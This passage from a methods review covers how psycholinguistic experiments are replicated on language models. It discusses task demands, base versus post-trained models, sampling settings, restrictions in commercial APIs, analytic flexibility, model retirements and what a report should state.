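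Success on a test can also misrepresent what a model is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. They argue that researchers usually apply this distinction between performance and ability to language models only to discount good results. But applying it to failures can become an excuse, because someone can always suggest another obstacle. The suggestion is useful only if researchers can remove the obstacle and see whether the result changes.

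### Task demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) examines two common task demands, which are challenges unrelated to the ability under study. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in four areas. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared writing the answer with choosing between given answers. For predicting words and recognizing grammatical sentences, they compared answering a question about the text with assigning probabilities to the text directly. Where answers were right or wrong, they measured the effect of the extra demand as follows:

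demand gap = log odds of success on the less demanding task − log odds of success on the more demanding one

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the proportion correct. Suppose a small model scores 80 percent on the less demanding task and 50 percent on the more demanding one. The gap between its log odds on the two tasks is 1.39 − 0 = 1.39. If a large model scores 95 and 90 percent, its gap is 2.94 − 2.20, or about 0.75. The extra demand hurts the small model more, so the more demanding task exaggerates the difference in ability between the models.

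The performance gap between more and less demanding tasks shrank significantly with model size in three of the four areas, though only just for grammar (p = .046). It did not in the fourth, a set of trick problems where larger models tended to favor a tempting wrong answer. The pattern was also missing in the Pythia family of models. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tasks.

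Task demands may also explain why Vicuna replicated fewer human effects than ChatGPT. Vicuna was probably the smaller model, and many of the experiments required it to interpret a question and answer in a fixed format. Hu and Frank tested only base models, so their results do not show how much these demands affected Vicuna, which had been trained to follow instructions. Repeating the failed experiments with a less demanding measure would help show whether the demands contributed to the failures.

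### Misunderstood tasks and split words

BERT's failure on the wug test shows that a task can suit a model badly. BERT fills in blanks, and the models' wrong answers included "child" for *nandy* and "tree" for *watellite*, which probably came from BERT. These are reasonable ways to complete "Now there are two ..." if nothing indicates that the word must be the plural of the invented one. If BERT had only one blank to fill, it may also have been unable to produce *nandies*, which is unlikely to be a single entry in its vocabulary. Including BERT in the analysis makes the models significantly worse than people overall (p = .015), but that difference is weak evidence about whether BERT has learned how plurals work.

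A required answer format can cause the same problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may be unable to answer in the required form when asked about a character's false belief, yet still give the right completion a higher probability than a wrong one.

Instructions can also lose their influence during a session. In Cai and colleagues' *bonnet* experiment, the partner's dialect affected ChatGPT less and less as the session went on, which did not happen with people. Cai and colleagues suggest that the earlier context lost influence. But people heard the partner's accent in every word, while ChatGPT read a single introduction at the start. Repeating the introduction before each word would test whether this difference in procedure caused the decline.

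The way models split words into tokens is a more basic obstacle. Cai and colleagues suspect that it caused the models' failure on short and long words such as *roach* and *cockroach*. A researcher could test this by dividing the word pairs into those that share a token and those that do not. If splitting is the cause, the models should show the human effect more strongly for pairs that share a token. The two groups would need to be similar in other ways, such as how common the words are.

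### Adding controls to an experiment

One experiment can test several of these explanations. The table lists four controls for the study of implausible sentences, in which people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle.

| Control | Example | Result that would suggest another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New items | "The chef handed the spoon the waiter" | The effect disappears, so the model may have memorized the old items |
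| Reversed meaning | A story in which a living candle adopts the daughter comes first | The model still says that the daughter received the candle, so it may be ignoring the story |
| Comprehension check | "The mother gave the daughter the candle", with the same question | The model often answers incorrectly, so it cannot do the task reliably |
| Easier version of the task | The researcher compares the probabilities of "The daughter received the candle" and "The candle received the daughter" | The effect appears only here, so the original question may have hidden it |

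Researchers need to run the first three controls on people too. Some readers might also overlook the living candle, and a model that ignores it would then be like them. New sentences can be harder or easier than the old ones, so a weaker effect in the model suggests memorization only if the effect stays the same in people.

The plausible sentences in the original experiment already served as a comprehension check, and Vicuna often gave the wrong meaning for them. Researchers should decide how many such errors they will accept before seeing which models show the effect, so that the results don't influence the limit. An easier version of the experiment also needs its own check. The model might prefer "The daughter received the candle" because it is the more likely sentence, so researchers have to measure how much this preference changes between the two implausible structures.

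Once researchers publish new items, those items can end up in the training text of later models, so the next replication will need new ones.

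## Which model should be tested, and with which settings?

Most replications of whole experiments have used assistants such as ChatGPT, which follow instructions and are easy to access. The largest comparison so far suggests that assistants predict people's answers slightly worse than the base models they were built from, and that the gap is among the largest in language experiments. Settings can also enlarge or hide an effect, and the newest commercial models let researchers control very few of them.

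### Predicting a person's next answer

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, the stimuli and every answer in order.

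In one experiment, people pressed E if a compound word exists in English and R if it does not. One participant correctly accepted "bloodshed" but rejected "seaplane", which is a real word. A model reads the transcript up to each answer and assigns a probability to the key the person pressed next. Its score is the average surprisal of the human answers, here with natural logarithms:

score = average of −ln P(person's answer | transcript so far)

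A lower score means a better prediction. The table shows two invented models predicting this participant.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of E for "bloodshed" | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Probability of R for "seaplane" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Score | 0.71 | 1.97 |

Model B is better at recognizing English words, but Model A is better at predicting this person because it allowed for a mistake.

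Binz and colleagues scored models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on data from participants they had set aside for testing. The base model beat its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The gap, measured with Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

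These gaps are consistent but small. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the base model beats one from the post-trained model about 53 percent of the time.

In the Qwen family, the gap between base models and models trained to follow instructions has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so newer assistants do not necessarily predict people worse than older ones did.

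### Why post-trained models fit worse

Post-training often makes a model's output less varied, which may contribute to the result but cannot be the only cause. In the invented example, both models give E the higher probability for "seaplane", so they make the same wrong prediction. Model B scores worse only because it gives E an even higher probability. If this were the only effect of post-training, post-trained models would predict the right key as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues checked this in experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that the post-trained models were right less often.

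The plain transcripts used in the main analysis did not put the assistants at a disadvantage. Assistants are trained on chats, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, but adding each model's usual chat markers made its predictions worse.

The gap appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models fit language experiments well because they are models of human language, and that later training optimizes them for other goals. In reasoning tasks, training for correct answers may remove the human errors that a base model has learned. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

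The psycholinguistic data also leave out much of the field. The 16 datasets that Binz and colleagues list as new in Psych-201 include judgments of words and grammar, word associations, text comprehension and tests of what speakers imply. None covers structural priming or reading times, though Binz and colleagues cite an earlier study of reading times that also found that base models predicted them better.

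Predicting a person's answers is also a different task from taking part in an experiment. The model always continues from a human's earlier answers, an approach Cao and colleagues objected to when they built MindGym. A model can also predict individual answers slightly better without more closely matching the difference between conditions found in people. The study is therefore good evidence about which models' probabilities fit people best, but only indirect evidence about which models would reproduce more published effects.

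### Personas and training on human answers

Researchers often try to make an assistant more humanlike by telling it whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by starting each transcript with a short interview that gave details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. This barely changed how well the models predicted that person's answers (*d* from −0.02 to 0.02). The interviews were no more useful in developmental studies, where age is known to matter.

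One likely reason is that the transcript already shows how the person has been answering, which may be more informative than the person's age. The result therefore does not rule out some benefit from personas when a model has no earlier answers. It also leaves open whether personas make a simulated *group* more realistic.

Training on human answers had a larger effect. Centaur, the Llama model trained on an earlier version of this collection, predicted people better than it did before that training on experiments outside its training data, with an average *d* of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. Post-training can therefore bring a model closer to people when it trains the model to predict human behavior.

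Such models are still not a safe default. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on behavioral data often lag behind at predicting individuals, while general-purpose models tend to understate how much people differ. When moral scenarios were reworded, Centaur's ratings also changed far less than people's did. Researchers who want to use a model trained on behavioral data should test it on the kind of experiment they plan to run.

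### When to test an assistant

An assistant is the right choice when the question is about assistants, which millions of people use. A base model's probabilities are poor evidence of how ChatGPT will interpret an ambiguous request. Assistants are also easier to run through a whole session, because they can follow instructions and answer in the required form. A base model needs a prompt that looks like a transcript, and it may continue past its answer and write the next trial.

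Base models are sometimes unavailable or impractical. Companies generally sell access only to the post-trained versions of their strongest models, and Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base versions in the largest sizes. A long session may also exceed a small model's token limit. When Oh and Gobet trained small models on session transcripts, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 39.6 percent of the trials, compared with 2.5 percent at 32,768 tokens.

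A base model is the better test of claims about what a system can learn from text alone, because it has not been trained on instructions or human feedback. When both base and post-trained versions are available, running both shows whether an effect depends on post-training. For example, repetition priming faded with distance in most post-trained models but in none of the base models.

### How temperature changes an effect

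Temperature changes the size of an effect as well as the amount of noise. When a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them a probability of *p*, the share of that answer at temperature *T* is:

share = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose a model's probability of a PO completion is 20 percentage points higher after a PO prime than after a DO prime. The table shows the effect a researcher would observe at four temperatures, for two models that differ in how much they favor PO overall.

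| Temperature | Probabilities of 60% and 40% | Probabilities of 80% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 38 points | 25 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 10 points | 12 points |

At a temperature close to 0, a 20-point difference between two probabilities can look like a total reversal if they fall on opposite sides of 50 percent, or like no effect at all if they fall on the same side. A temperature of 1 reproduces the model's own probabilities, so it is the natural choice for comparing response distributions. A low temperature is useful for finding a model's preferred answer, but not for measuring how strong the preference is.

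A related setting, top-p, removes unlikely words before the model draws one. At a top-p of 0.9, an answer with a probability of 5 percent will never appear if the other answer has 95 percent. Researchers who want the full distribution should leave top-p at 1.

### What commercial models still allow

Many current models no longer let researchers set the temperature. They also reason before they answer, often without showing the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests that use reasoning must leave out temperature, top-p and word probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so these options are never available for them. Researchers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

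Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit temperature and top-p. Reasoning is always on in both models, and asking for a direct answer does not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a researcher who compares them without setting the effort will test them under different conditions. Effort can matter a great deal, as it did when GPT-5 answered questions about garden-path sentences.

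Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes this behavior for that model, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* does so for Claude 5 Sonnet on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A paper could therefore report a temperature of 0 that had no effect on the answers. Some newer models may also not return word probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still supplied them.

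Researchers can't do matched-pair testing on reasoning models that don't return probabilities, and they have to estimate the response distribution from repeated runs. Measuring a response rate near 50 percent to within 5 percentage points takes almost 400 runs for each item and condition, and the researcher pays for the reasoning in every run.

Sentence completion has become harder too. Researchers could once write the start of the model's reply, such as "The patient showed", and have the model continue it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash reject such requests, so researchers have to put the fragment in the user's message and ask for a completion. Fable 5.2 also returns an error by default if researchers change an earlier message and send back the reasoning that followed it. A priming study that replaces a prime the model wrote with a prepared one would have to leave that reasoning out.

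Model versions can also differ in how they handle the system prompt, or system message. OpenAI changed how GPT-6.2 treats the field for these instructions, so the same code may present the task differently to GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. On a chat website, the company may add a system prompt that the researcher cannot see.

Open models avoid most of these problems, because researchers who run them directly can set the temperature, read every probability and see the exact prompt. They are therefore the better choice for most questions about how language models process sentences. The main drawback is that the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

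### How far the choices can move a result

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such decisions matter when researchers use models to simulate people. The first study used answers from 85 people to two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings toward two racial groups. People's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .26. Cummins then simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways by varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the questions came together or separately.

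The simulated correlations ranged from −.40 to .78. One GPT-3.5 configuration gave .24 at a temperature of 1, very close to the human figure. Changing only the temperature gave .17 at 0, .00 at 0.5 and −.18 at 1.5.

Some of this variation is noise. A correlation from 85 simulated people has a standard error of about .11, so the drop from .24 to .00 could be chance. The human figure is also imprecise. When Cummins repeatedly split the participants in half, the two halves' correlations typically differed by .24, almost as much as the models' results differed from those of a human half (.26). But noise cannot easily explain a range from −.40 to .78, which also appeared among the configurations with a temperature of 0.

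No configuration was best for everything. Configurations that ranked participants more accurately on the justice questionnaire tended to estimate the correlation between the two questionnaires less accurately. Personal details improved the ranking of participants, unlike in Binz and colleagues' test, perhaps because these models had no earlier answers to learn from. Still, no configuration's ranking correlated above .40 with the human ranking.

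The second study revisited a published simulation of American survey respondents. The original researchers had measured how the survey answers related to one another in people and in GPT-3, and found that the two patterns correlated at .72. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. Only 53 configurations produced enough usable answers, and their correlations ranged from .23 to .84. A researcher who tried only one configuration could have concluded that the method works well or that it hardly works, depending on the choice.

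Neither study was about psycholinguistics, so the ranges do not apply directly to that field. But similar choices, such as the number of trials per run and the method of scoring multiple-choice answers, have changed results there too.

Cummins recommends deciding in advance which human result the model should match and how to measure the match, then reporting the results of all reasonable configurations. Researchers with human data can also choose a configuration on one half of the participants and test it on the other. This worked fairly well with 500 people, where the best configuration's correlation fell only from .88 to .80. It failed with 85 people, where the configuration that came within .003 of the human correlation in the first half was off by .381 in the second.

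### Models that disappear or change

Most of the commercial models used in the published replications are no longer available or soon won't be. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer reference page, and from OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements.

| Replication | Models tested | OpenAI's shutdown dates |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 12 experiments | ChatGPT (presumably GPT-3.5), Vicuna | GPT-3.5 Turbo: October 23, 2026 |
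| Illán Castillo and Valenzuela, verbs of motion | GPT-4 or o1 | Both: October 23, 2026 |
| Duan and colleagues, humanlikeness benchmark | About 20, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o: January 14, 2027 |
| Ma and Xu, artificial languages | GPT-4o, o3-mini | o3-mini: October 23, 2026 |
| Tanaka and colleagues, neglect-zero effect | Gemma 3, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 nano: December 11, 2026 |
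| Amouyal and colleagues, difficult sentences | 31, including GPT-5 and o4-mini | GPT-5: December 11, 2026; o4-mini: October 23, 2026 |

Particular versions often disappear earlier. OpenAI scheduled the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to shut down in September 2024. The company promises at least six months' notice for most models, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. Peer review of a paper can take longer than six months. Anyone with a copy of Vicuna or Llama 3.1 can still run it.

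The model behind a name such as "gpt-4o" can also change over time, while a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" identifies one version. OpenAI's reference page lists a dated name for GPT-5.5 but only undated ones for the GPT-6 models. Even a fixed version may not give the same answer twice. The page describes a `seed` setting meant to make random draws repeatable, but OpenAI never guaranteed identical results and has since deprecated it.

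Published replications also lag behind the models people now use. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested five models on two Italian experiments with invented words. In one, a model had to choose whether *enfi* or *mavinchi* was closer in meaning to the Italian word for alcoholism. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Minerva, a smaller model trained mainly on Italian and English text. They showed little of the human sensitivity to parts of words. The paper appeared in October 2026, the same month OpenAI had set for shutting down o4-mini.

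Nobody seems to have published a replication of a whole psycholinguistic experiment using Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 yet. The published failures are therefore weak evidence of how these models would perform. The published successes may not generalize to them either, since the gap between base and post-trained models has grown in at least one model family.

### What a report should state

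Another team can repeat a study only if the report describes both the experiment and the system that produced the responses. The table lists the details that most affect the results.

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact name and version, whether it is a base or post-trained model, and which company or software ran it |
| Dates | The first and last day of data collection |
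| Prompt | The full text of every message, including the system prompt and any chat markers |
| Session | Trials per run, their order, the fillers, and which earlier answers and reasoning stayed in view |
| Settings | Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and length limit, and any setting the service rejected or ignored |
| Responses | The output that counted as the answer, the coding rules, and the share of unusable answers in each condition |
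| Analysis | Items, runs per item, the statistical model, and the planned standard of success |
| Alternatives | Every other model, prompt and setting the researchers tried, with its results |

For commercial models, researchers should also publish every raw answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which examines how language models describe themselves, does this because these models change over time. It lists each model's exact name, reasoning settings and query dates, and treats the stored answers as the reference for its results. Other researchers can then recode and reanalyze the answers after a company withdraws the model, although they can no longer test it on new items.
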